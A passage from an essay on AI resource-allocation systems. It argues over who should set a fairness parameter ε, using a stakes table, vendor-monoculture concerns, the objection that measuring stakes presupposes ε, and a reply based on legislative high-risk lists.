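| Private writing assistant | Low | Easy | Almost none | The user, if it arises at all |
| ARMMAN's call list | Moderate | Hard | All the enrolled mothers | The charity, within a range the mothers have approved |
| Public benefits or emergency triage | Very high | Nearly impossible | All claimants or patients | A legislature or a body it authorises, within limits set by rights |

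A system's position on the scale can change. One assistant that books a medical appointment for its user has little effect on strangers. If millions of assistants competed for the same appointments, people without an assistant could end up last in every queue, and the assistants' rules would become a public matter.

Even a patient who can easily change clinics may not be able to change the ε applied to them. If they have ten clinics to choose from but all ten use one vendor's model with the same ε, switching makes no difference to that value. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against monopolies and against systems whose values are too similar. Those safeguards would help someone as remote as Ana less than they would help patients who can travel.

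The best objection to the sliding scale is that nobody can measure the stakes without already having a view about ε. Suppose one scheduler cuts 1,000 people from nine visits to eight, and another cuts 20 people from four visits to one. At ε = 0 the first does far more harm, with 1,000 lost visits against 60. At ε = 2 the second does slightly more. An official deciding which scheduler needs a public mandate would therefore have to settle part of the question that the mandate was meant to settle.

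This objection is correct, but it affects only systems in the middle of the scale. Whatever the value of ε, the stakes are high for emergency triage and low for a writing assistant. For the systems in between, a legislature can list the kinds that need public approval, as the EU does with its high-risk category, and give affected people a way to challenge the list. If the legislature left home care off the list because the total number of lost visits was small, it would have assumed an ε near zero, and Ana would have good grounds for a challenge.
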